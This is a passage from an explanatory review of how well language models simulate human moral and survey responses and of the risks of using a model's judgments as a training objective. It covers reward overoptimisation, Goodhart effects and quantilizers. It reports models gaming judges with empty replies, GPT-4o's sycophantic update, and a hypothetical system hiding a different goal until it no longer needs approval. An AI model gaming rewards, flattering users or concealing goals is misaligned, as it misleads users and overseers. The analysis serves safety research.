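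Around 187 people rated each version, so their averages are accurate to within a few tenths of a point, and random error can't explain the drop. The models may have treated some of the changes as typing errors, although they were told that strange wording was intentional. A newer and stronger model might detect the changes. Even so, a high correlation on familiar scenarios did not guarantee one on unfamiliar scenarios, where researchers most need predictions.

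### The same verdict for different reasons

Recent models match people's verdicts well on ordinary moral cases, but their reasons can differ. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short cases, with three people from a pool of five judging each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, about as often as two people agreed with each other (88.1%).

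When people and models judged an everyday act to be wrong, they also chose one or more of ten principles that it violated, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises or showing respect. The overlap between two judges' principles, measured in the same way as IdeaTaste measured shared citations, averaged 0.42 for two people, 0.35 for a person and a model, and 0.69 for two of the three strongest models.

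Machidon and colleagues conclude that a matching verdict doesn't show that a model relies on the same moral grounds as people. Their data support this, but the gap between 0.42 and 0.35 is modest, and the figure for models includes four weaker models. The gap between 0.42 and 0.69 is larger, and it means that anyone who replaced a panel of people with several models would see far more agreement about reasons than there is among people.

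*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found a larger gap using a single story, in which a physician learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and models rated the physician's moral character and motives from 1 to 6. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

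| Rating | People (125) | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

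People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud, but they didn't think the physician was more motivated to help others, and they suspected more hostility. All five models rated the physician as more motivated to help, and three rated the physician as less hostile. The models' ratings of moral character still correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95, although each correlation rests on only four averages. A hospital that used the models to find out why staff distrust whistleblowers would miss much of that suspicion.

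### Simulated voters

Opinion surveys are a harder test because they are designed to measure disagreement. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 answer as participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running political survey. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), the model could reproduce the overall distribution of answers in different demographic groups. Argyle and colleagues called these simulated groups "silicon samples".

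Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions that models express with those of American demographic groups. According to Dillion and colleagues' summary of the results, most models failed to capture the views of people over 65 and the highly religious. GPT models gave too much weight to the views of liberal, educated and higher-income people, while some base models were closer to moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic people. Post-training may therefore change which groups a model resembles, as well as how varied its answers are.

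Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, 2024) had ChatGPT answer as different people and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average scores were close to those in the American National Election Studies (ANES) from 2016 to 2020, but ChatGPT's answers varied less than real people's. The estimated relationships between people's characteristics and their feelings were also often wrong, and the answers changed with the prompt's wording and over time.

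Simulated answers that vary too little can make a survey look more precise than it is. If they are only half as spread out as real answers, the calculated margin of error is also half as large, as if the survey had four times as many participants, but any error in the average remains.

Newer models have not solved this problem. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, GPT-3's answers to four ANES questions were about as spread out as people's. On a different set of questions, the newer GPT-4.1's answers had only 63% of the human spread. Wu and Dreher also cite a comparison of 15 models across seven major social surveys that found too little variation in the models' answers. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* compared 2,000 American adults with a matched simulated sample and found that the simulation failed to reproduce people's answers on both political and other topics. Verasight,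 which published the report, is a polling firm with a commercial interest in surveys of real people.

### Interviews and digital twins

A few words about age, income and party leave out most of what makes people different. Joon Sung Park and colleagues therefore interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to a language model so that it could answer as each person. According to Ahn and colleagues, the model reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

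Other researchers have built digital twins, simulated respondents that each represent one particular person. Olivier Toubia and colleagues built twins of 2,058 people from their answers to Twin-2K-500, a survey of more than 500 questions. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of that study, the twins scored 72.65 out of 100 for accuracy on questions held back from them. People scored 81.63 when they answered the same questions again, so the twins reached 89% of human consistency.

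Tianyi Peng and colleagues then used the twins in 19 new studies, together called the Megastudy, and came to a much less favourable conclusion. For each question, they correlated the twins' answers with those of the people they represented, and the average correlation was only about 0.20. If answers follow a normal distribution, comparing two twins' answers at that correlation would correctly identify which of the two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

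### How an average can look like a person

Ahn and colleagues explain why the same twins looked good in one study and poor in the other. Suppose three residents rate four proposals for their town from 0 to 100, and a model predicts the average answer for each of them.

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Model's answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free museum entry | 100 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Night trams | 50 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
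| A car race | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Higher parking fees | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Correlation with the model | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.92 | – |

The correlations are high because all three residents like free museum entry much more than higher parking fees. The model's average error is 10 points, so it would score 90 out of 100 for accuracy. Yet it gives the same answer about the car race for Ana, who is fairly keen, and for Chloe, who is not. A model that ranked the residents correctly on every proposal but put every answer 10 points too low would have the same average error.

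To test individual agreement, Ahn and colleagues subtract people's average answer to a question from each person's answer and from the model's prediction for that person. They then correlate the two sets of differences across all people and questions and square the correlation. The first model in the example has no differences left after the subtraction, so it explains none of the variation between residents, while the second explains all of it.

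They applied this test to four datasets. The table also gives the accuracy of a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of other people's answers to the same question. SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social-science experiments. Its model is a version of Qwen2.5 14B trained on 170 of them and tested on the other 40.

| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Average-answer accuracy | Differences between people explained | Spread of answers (people = 1) |
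|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% | 0.99 |
| SocSci210, trained Qwen | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% | 0.49 |

The average answer did better than the model in every dataset. In Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, compared with the twins' 89%. This comparison favours the average because it is calculated from other people's answers to the same question, which the twins don't have. The percentages of differences explained are therefore stronger evidence that the models capture little about individuals.

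The models did use some information about each person. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants at random, the share of differences explained fell from 4.4% to less than 0.04%. But the effect was small, and most studies would not have detected how small it was. Of the 52 empirical papers Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only average agreement and 11 checked the spread of answers. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of these used the average answer as a baseline.

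Park and colleagues' 85% has a similar limitation. They compared the model's answers with people's own repeated answers, but didn't first remove the average answer to each question. The interviews may well have helped the model distinguish between people, but the 85% alone can't show how much. The 92.6% from Twin-2K-500 doesn't show how well the average answer would have done on the General Social Survey either, because the questions were different.

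### What a richer description adds

A low score might simply mean that people answer inconsistently. To find out, Ahn and colleagues used 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They divided each answer into four parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{question's average} + \text{person's tendency} + \text{person's view of this question} + \text{noise}.$$

A person's tendency is how far their answers generally fall above or below average. In the town example, all three residents have the same average rating, 55, so they differ only in their views of particular proposals.

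After the question averages were removed, 54.8% of the variation in answers came from people's views of particular questions, 38.8% from noise, and 6.4% from people's general tendencies. The model captured about a third of the variation from general tendencies but only a tenth of the variation from views of particular questions. A person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of the variation from those views, so most of what the model missed was stable enough to predict at least in part.

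More information about a person helped only slightly. With no description, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the differences between people in the Megastudy. Basic demographics raised this to 2.2%, and the person's full survey record to 4.4%. None of the other models tested with personal descriptions, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better than GPT-4.1.

A long description may still contain nothing relevant to the question. Someone's income, personality and test scores reveal little about whether they like jazz or coriander. The results fit this explanation. The part of people's particular views that the model captured accounted for 13.4% of the variation between people on ten questions about government policy, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions, although people's particular views were about equally stable in both sets.

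Missing information is only part of the explanation. Ahn and colleagues also used the same survey records in a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that learns how much weight to give each piece of information. It explained 9.0% of the differences in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models did. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question, but the records clearly contained useful information that the language models had not used.

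Training the models on people's answers did not close the gap. In the Megastudy, it raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model then captured less of how individuals differ (1.7% of the variation between people, down from 4.3%) and predicted the average answers less accurately.

In SocSci210, one trained version of Qwen explained 7.6% of the differences between people in the experiments it had trained on but only 0.7% in new ones. Anyone who wants a twin to answer new questions should therefore test it on questions, and preferably whole studies, that it was not trained on.

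### The direction and size of an effect

Many psychologists want to know whether changing something, such as a label on a news story, shifts the average answer, and don't need to predict what any one person will say. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) proposed testing models by simulating whole groups of participants in well-known experiments, which can also reveal consistent distortions in the simulations.

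A later study by Ziyan Cui and colleagues covered 156 experiments in psychology and management. Hoq and Weninger (2026) report in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the size of an effect depends on another factor, such as a participant's politics. The simulated effects were often larger than the human ones, and some appeared where the original studies had found no effect.

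For a closer comparison of models with people, Hoq and Weninger asked 522 Americans to rate the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half saw only the headlines, and the rest also saw an AI system's assessment of each, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". Three language models then gave a rating for every combination of participant and headline, based on the participant's political affiliation and any available demographic details.

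People rated politically neutral headlines as the most accurate, followed by headlines that favoured their own side, then headlines that favoured the other side. The second column of the table shows the difference in ratings between own-side and other-side headlines, in points. The next two columns give partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that an effect accounts for. The last column shows how closely changes in the model's ratings matched changes in people's ratings across combinations of headline, political group and assessment.

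| Rater | Own side minus other side | Effect of the assessment | Difference in that effect between political groups | Correlation with changes in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.002 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.002 | negligible | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 0 | 0.168 | 0.011 | 0.72 |

All three models reproduced the overall rise in ratings when people saw the assessments. GPT-5.2 also came close to matching the size of that rise and the political gap. Gemma shrank the political gap to about a third of its true size but exaggerated how much the effect of the assessments differed between political groups. Llama showed no political gap.

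Partial eta squared, which is 0.168 for Llama, depends on both how far a label shifts the ratings and how much they vary for other reasons. If a label raises the average by 0.2 points and ratings have a standard deviation of 2, it accounts for about 0.25% of the variation. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same increase accounts for about 3.8%. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes random variation, so some of Llama's apparently huge overreaction may come from uniform ratings. A comparison in rating points would be easier to interpret.

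Hoq and Weninger conclude that models are more reliable for finding the direction of an effect than for estimating its size or how it varies across groups. Their results also suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, since GPT-5.2 did much better than the two small models. But this was one experiment in one country, and they did not test whether the models matched individual participants.

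### Which people the models match best

A model that mostly reproduces averages will be least accurate for people with unusual views. Suppose 90% of a population rate a practice 80 and the other 10% rate it 20. A model that answers with the average, 74, is off by 6 points for the majority and 54 points for the minority. Its average error is only 10.8 points, so a good overall score can hide a very poor match for the minority.

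A model's training partly determines which views it treats as unusual. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short descriptions of wrongdoing with human ratings from 2015. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, which fits GPT-3.5's failure to condemn the disloyal coaches. Moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into these categories, associates this pattern with political liberals. Some of the gap could reflect changes in people's attitudes since 2015.

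In Ziaei's study of twelve countries, post-training removed much more of the variation in answers for non-Western countries than for rich Western ones. Dillion and colleagues had expected models to be most accurate for Western English speakers, and warned that a model can't represent people such as the Hadza of Tanzania, whose culture is missing from its training data.

Schröder and colleagues cite apparently conflicting findings on culture. In one study, GPT-4o agreed well with people across various cultures. In another, models failed to simulate cultural diversity even when told whom to represent. Both findings could be correct. If people in most countries consider murder worse than lying, a model can correlate highly with each country's ratings and still miss how countries differ.

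Describing the respondent doesn't reliably solve this, because the description can have too little effect on one question and too much on another. In the whistleblower study, increasing a simulated person's age by about 16 years changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, the post-trained models made political differences about twice as large as they really were.

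The language of the question might matter too, but testing that requires asking the same question in several languages. Machidon and colleagues included two models adapted for Slovene but presented every case in English, so their results can't show whether those models would represent Slovene speakers better in Slovene.

### Using simulations for pilot studies

Many supporters of simulated respondents want to use them alongside people. Dillion and colleagues suggest using models to develop hypotheses, try out questions before a survey and provide an extra check on human results. They recommend that researchers let a model's answers shift their beliefs only slightly. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) describes an article in which Igor Grossmann and co-authors similarly claim that simulations could at least generate hypotheses for researchers to confirm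 with people.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that simulations could explore situations that researchers can't easily create, such as possible futures, and test large policy changes in advance. Simulations can also save money. Nautilus' *Why are we using machines to study our inner lives* cites exploratory research that cost $2,125 with simulated participants and would have cost an estimated $375,000 with people.

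Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, accept small uses of this kind but object to calling them replacement. They also point out that a pilot study should reveal which questions confuse people, and a model that reads exceptionally well may not be confused by them. If a model gives a surprising answer to a new moral question, researchers need to check with people to learn whether the answer is a discovery or a mistake. They would still need to do this with a future model that had a better record, because moral views change and the model would have learned from past text.

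Screening hypotheses with a model also risks discarding true ones. If the published effects in Cui and colleagues' collection are real, a psychologist who dropped every hypothesis that GPT-4 failed to support would miss 19% to 27% of the true main effects and 37% to 54% of the true interactions. A model is safer for deciding which hypotheses to test first, because people can still correct its mistakes when the others are tested later.

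## Using a model's picture of human values as an objective

In a pilot study, people still answer the final survey, so their answers may reveal the model's mistakes. A more ambitious use is to give the model's verdicts to another system as its objective, the quantity it tries to maximize. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that GPT-4 had already gone a long way towards supplying such an objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disagreed in the comments. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI may pursue the wrong goals.

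### A callable function for human values

Barnett starts from stories MIRI told before language models worked well. In one of Yudkowsky's, someone asks a genie to move their mother further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. The wisher also cared about her health but never mentioned it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. People care about so many things that nobody can write them all into an objective, and a powerful system may sacrifice whatever is left out.

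Barnett's argument that language models have eased this problem runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones in ordinary cases almost as well as an average person.
2. It gives its verdict when asked, so a program can call it like a function, with a description of an outcome as the input and a verdict as the output.
3. Anyone who needs a function that reflects human values therefore has one, or soon will, about as accurate as a person's judgement.

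The second step separates Barnett's claim from the weaker one that GPT-4 understands human values. A system could understand them perfectly and still lie or stay silent. Barnett claims that one part of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), specifying what people value, turned out to be easier than MIRI had suggested. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment as a whole is easy. In the comments on his essay, he accepted a reader's summary that a few lines of code telling a system to ask GPT what is good can now replace an impossibly long list.

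The evidence for the first step is good for familiar cases, but models did much worse after Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in well-known moral scenarios.

The phrase "the human value function" also suggests that there is only one, and a single number for each outcome hides any disagreement within the group. If 60% of a town would rate a new road 90 and the other 40% would rate it 10, the average is 58, so the road would rank above a new bench that everyone rates 57.

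### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the difficulty is getting a particular goal into a system's preferences, and that complex values make this harder because there is more to get right. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They might be useful if anyone could build the machine, but the roughness of existing bearings is not what prevents people from building it.

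Bensinger explained why a system might predict well without having good preferences. Reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, and training for accuracy in almost any field will correct it. Being less moral doesn't make a system worse at predicting eclipses, so general ability doesn't automatically bring good values.

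Another commenter objected that training can penalize whatever its designers choose. If half the training examples reward the right action, a wrong preference lowers the system's score as much as a factual error does. Bensinger replied with the example of a system whose designers want it to fill the universe with diamonds. Suppose its actual goal is to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that making diamonds is the best way to achieve that, perhaps because its programmers want diamonds. It will score as well in training as a system with the intended goal, so the two can't be distinguished by training.

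The commenter replied that feedback becomes more precise as a system learns, so one that has learned never to lie will later be penalised for refusing to lie to Nazis. This fairly describes how training corrects errors that show up in behaviour, but the pi calculator makes no such errors until it stops needing its programmers' approval.

Two later pieces restate the disagreement for models trained on human text. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that these models learn ideas like honesty and helpfulness very early, which might help training attach motives to them, although a system can understand an idea without being motivated by it. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, answers that a jumble of human concepts won't make a good set of drives, and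 calls caring in exactly the right way "a narrow target".

Predicting human values and pursuing them are less separate in current systems than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it starts with everything the language model has learned, as one reader of Barnett's essay noted. Training a second model against the reward model's scores may not give the second model human values, but it does make its behaviour depend directly on a prediction of what people will approve of.

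Barnett and his critics also disagreed about what MIRI had argued. Barnett quoted a 2017 page that described a function from "a complete but purely physical description of the universe" to true value, and said that having one would probably solve the whole problem. Bensinger said that MIRI had never considered the kind of tool Barnett described to be an important part of alignment. The two may have had different functions in mind. GPT-4 takes a paragraph of text and returns roughly what people would say about it, so its answer doesn't account for anything the paragraph omits or for how people would change their minds on reflection.

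### The options that an optimiser finds

Even a system that faithfully pursued the function would need the function to be accurate on the options it chooses. A strong optimiser searches a very large number of possibilities for the highest score rather than sampling them at random, and an option can score highly either because it is good or because the function overrates it. Barnett's argument therefore also has to assume that the model's predictions stay accurate on the options a strong optimiser selects.

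Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but questioned whether this would survive much stronger optimisation. He said he would revise his view if developers could make models resistant to jailbreaks without extra filters. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. People usually find one by trying many prompts and keeping what works, which is a small example of searching for the cases a model gets wrong.

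Soares argued that even careful people can't directly write down what a superintelligence should optimise for. He thought they could do it indirectly, for instance by specifying a process for working out what they would want. He also argued that subtle flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect could compound into large differences in the result.

Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgement. The burning-building story was about judgements an ordinary person would make, and GPT-4 would make them too. This answers the story well, because anyone can see that throwing the mother out of a window is bad, but it doesn't help with an option whose fault nobody notices.

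Another reply in the thread compared calling GPT-4 to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. That also takes very little code, but few people would want to give a superintelligence such an objective. A defender of Barnett answered that, unlike someone on the phone, a language model inside the system is fast enough to consult about every decision and can take in far more of the context. Speed and context would prevent many mistakes, but speed also lets an optimiser test more options and so find more that the model still misjudges.

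### Training on a model's feedback

Developers already train models against other models' verdicts. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic popularised this with *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and used it in two stages:

1. A language model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. Further training teaches the model to produce answers like the rewritten ones.
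2. The new model writes two answers to each request. A language model reads a principle and chooses between them, and its choices help to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then pushes the answering model towards higher scores.

The language model supplied the choices about harmlessness, while people still supplied the choices about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found that the answering model exploited the score when they trained it for too long. It became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. When the judging model reasoned in writing before choosing, its choices became too confident, so the researchers limited its stated probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the answering model gave more extreme answers.

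The method has since spread to many other tasks. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that ranks its own answers in pairs against written criteria and learns from the rankings. Some criteria exist only to stop the model from exploiting the others. For example, they forbid answers that open with praise for the user or explain why they are good answers. Moonshot acknowledges that the criteria may still favour confident answers when some doubt would be more appropriate. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Also in 2026, Tong and colleagues trained an idea generator with rewards based on a model's predictions about citations.

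All of this can tolerate a model that makes some mistakes, but those mistakes must not become more common among the answers that training favours. Barnett's argument needs the same premise on a larger scale.

### What selection does to a score with errors

Suppose a library has 100 proposals for an evening talk and books the one that a model judge scores highest. Let $V$ be the true value of a proposal, which might be how much members would enjoy it, and let $E$ be the judge's error. The score is

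$$S = V + E.$$

Both $V$ and $E$ follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent. The correlation between score and value is then $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. A high score could come from a good talk, a lucky error or some of each, and the average true value of a talk with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}.$$

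The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The judge's scores are spread $\sqrt{2}$ times as widely, so the winning talk scores about 3.55. Its true value is half that, about 1.77, so the judge overrates the winner by about 1.77 points, although the judge's errors average zero over the whole list. A perfect judge would have picked a talk worth 2.51.

The library still does much better than it would by choosing at random, which would give it an average of 0. With errors like these, more searching always helps. If the correlation between score and value is $\rho$, the winner's true value is $\rho$ times that of a perfect judge's choice, so a judge with a correlation of 0.95 loses only 5%. Someone who believed that a model's errors were always like this could reasonably use it as an objective and expect a true value lower than the score.

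Now suppose that one proposal in 1,000 also contains something that makes the judge add 10 points, perhaps a phrase it always rewards. These proposals are as good as the rest on average. The table shows the effect on the winner.

| Proposals searched | Judge's score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | True value with rare blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
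| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

With ten proposals, the blunder hardly matters because the list seldom contains a proposal that triggers it. A list of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the overrated proposal then wins almost every time. The library would have done better to consider only 100 proposals. But the blunders lower the correlation between score and value only from 0.71 to 0.69, so a study of randomly chosen proposals would probably miss the problem.

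The gain can almost disappear if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. Half of the errors are still smaller than 1, but a few are enormous. For a large score $s$, the average true value is now about $2/s$, so beyond a certain point, options with higher scores are worse on average. The highest-scoring of 100 proposals has an average true value of only about 0.06, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 0.006, which is hardly better than picking a proposal at random.

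These cases are all examples of Goodhart's law. They show that the harm from making a measure the target depends on how its errors are distributed, especially among the highest scores, and an ordinary correlation gives little information about the errors there.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied this for reinforcement learning in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). A common safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward when the trained model's answers drift too far from the original model's. They proved that if the errors in the reward have heavy enough tails, a model can get an extremely high score while incurring almost no penalty and doing no more good than before. They also tested several existing reward models and found no sign of such heavy tails. Training can therefore fail to produce any real gain in theory, but the evidence doesn't show that this usually happens.

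### Measuring overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising a language model against an imperfect proxy for human judgement. Because people can't rate millions of answers, the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

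They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score changes the language model itself. To put both on one scale, they measured how far the final answers had moved from the original model's usual ones, using a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is

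$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 3.6 for the best of 100. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The gold score at first rises with the proxy score, then levels off and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, keeping the best of 100 answers gives a gold score of 1.18, and the peak of 1.25 comes at about 1,400 answers. In this example, a developer who stops well before the peak still gets most of the benefit.

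The formula for best-of-$n$ sampling can be compared with the library's talks. When errors are normal and independent, the true value of the highest-scoring option grows almost in proportion to $d$, which matches the $\alpha$ term. The $\beta$ term measures how far the proxy departs from this case, and it eventually outweighs the $\alpha$ term because it grows with $d^2$.

Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were of little use. For the same gain, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ sampling did. Penalising this movement helped about as much as stopping earlier.

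These curves are dated in that the models were small and the field has since changed its methods. They also show only how a proxy diverges from another model. If the gold model shares a weakness with the proxies, such as a preference for long answers, then answers that exploit it score as genuine improvements. The damage could therefore begin earlier than the curves suggest.

More recent work has found the same pattern in general-purpose model judges. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues trained a model on questions with known answers and used a language model to check whether each reply matched the reference answer. Training collapsed when the model stopped solving the problems and wrote only a short opening, such as a statement that it would work step by step, which the judge marked as correct. Some judges even marked a lone colon as correct. The researchers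 repaired their judge by training it on examples of these empty replies.

This failure was easy to spot because each question had a correct answer. A generator of research ideas could learn an equally empty trick, but there would be no correct answers to reveal it. The 2026 studies of idea generators don't settle whether this happened. Tong and colleagues relied on other language models as judges, which may share the training judge's weaknesses, and the two students in Gu and colleagues' study made too few comparisons.

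OpenAI had a related failure in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The proxy was people's own approval, so replacing a model judge with human ratings wouldn't have prevented the failure.

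*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the outcome of training depends mainly on whether the reward distinguishes excellent answers from very good ones, since the model soon stops giving poor answers. In studies of interestingness, model judges have done worst at choosing between similarly good options.

### Filtering a list and training against a score

Zhang and colleagues predicted that their judge of interestingness might eventually stop being a good indicator of what is interesting if someone fine-tuned a task generator to produce tasks that the judge rated as interesting.

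Their Crafter experiment avoided most of this pressure because GPT-3 only labelled a fixed list of tasks. The agent earned rewards for completing tasks, not for getting GPT-3's approval. No part of the system gained anything from a wrong label, and the tasks couldn't be altered to get better labels. There were also only two labels, so the system couldn't optimize for an extreme score.

The difference can be put into numbers. Suppose a share $p$ of all options would fool the judge.

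- A filter that keeps a share $f$ of the options and then picks one at random chooses a misleading option with probability at most $p/f$.
- Best-of-$n$ sampling does so with probability at most $np$.
- Training against the score has no such limit, because it changes how often the generator produces each kind of option.

If one option in 1,000 misleads the judge, a filter that keeps half of the options picks a misleading one at most once in 500 tries, and choosing the best of ten does so at most once in 100. But a generator that has learned what misleads the judge can produce it every time, as happened with the model that learned to write only opening phrases.

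Bradley and colleagues' search for good stories falls between filtering a model's outputs and training the model. The language model that wrote the stories stayed the same, but the effects of selection could build up over many rounds. This possible buildup is consistent with the finding that the judge's ratings matched people's less closely among the highest-scoring texts.

Zhang and colleagues never trained a generator against their judge, so they did not test their prediction. The experiments with reward models make it plausible, though they don't show how soon a judge of interestingness would fail. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues proposed "open-endedness with human feedback". People would rate the judge's output as often as necessary, and the developers would use the ratings to update the judge. Their paper compares this to teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to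 define but easy to recognise.

### Optimising less

One response to these results is that nobody has to optimise as hard as possible. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, worked out a cautious rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). Instead of taking the option with the highest score, the system picks at random from the top share $q$ of options that it would ordinarily consider. If the ordinary options carry an average harm of $c$, where harm is never negative, the expected harm of the chosen one is at most

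$$\frac{c}{q}.$$

Suppose the librarian in the example with rare blunders picks at random from the top-rated tenth of the proposals. The chance of picking an overrated one is at most 1%, and the average true value is about 1.23, compared with 0.97 for the top-rated proposal out of 1,000. The average stays at about 1.23 however long the list gets. If the judge made no blunders, though, picking this way would give up nearly half of the 2.29 that the top-rated proposal would bring.

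The guarantee depends on the ordinary options being safe. It covers a librarian choosing among proposals that people sent in, but $c$ may be large if a program designed to please the judge wrote the proposals. The rule also can't reach a result that hardly any ordinary option would achieve, so someone who wants a powerful system to do what no person has managed can't expect much with $q$ set at one tenth.

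This kind of restraint, which Yudkowsky called "soft optimization", was one of the things he said he would rather build into a system than a model's predictions about morality. He thought that people's writing doesn't contain it, because people don't have such values. Another commenter disagreed, saying that people discuss these ideas at length, so a language model can learn what the words mean. A model can learn to describe soft optimization this way, but the limit still has to come from how the system searches, since a system that merely predicts what a cautious person would say may search as hard as any other.

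Developers can also stop training early, but they can't use the proxy score to decide when. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. To detect that decline, a developer needs some other measure of quality, such as fresh human ratings of the latest answers.

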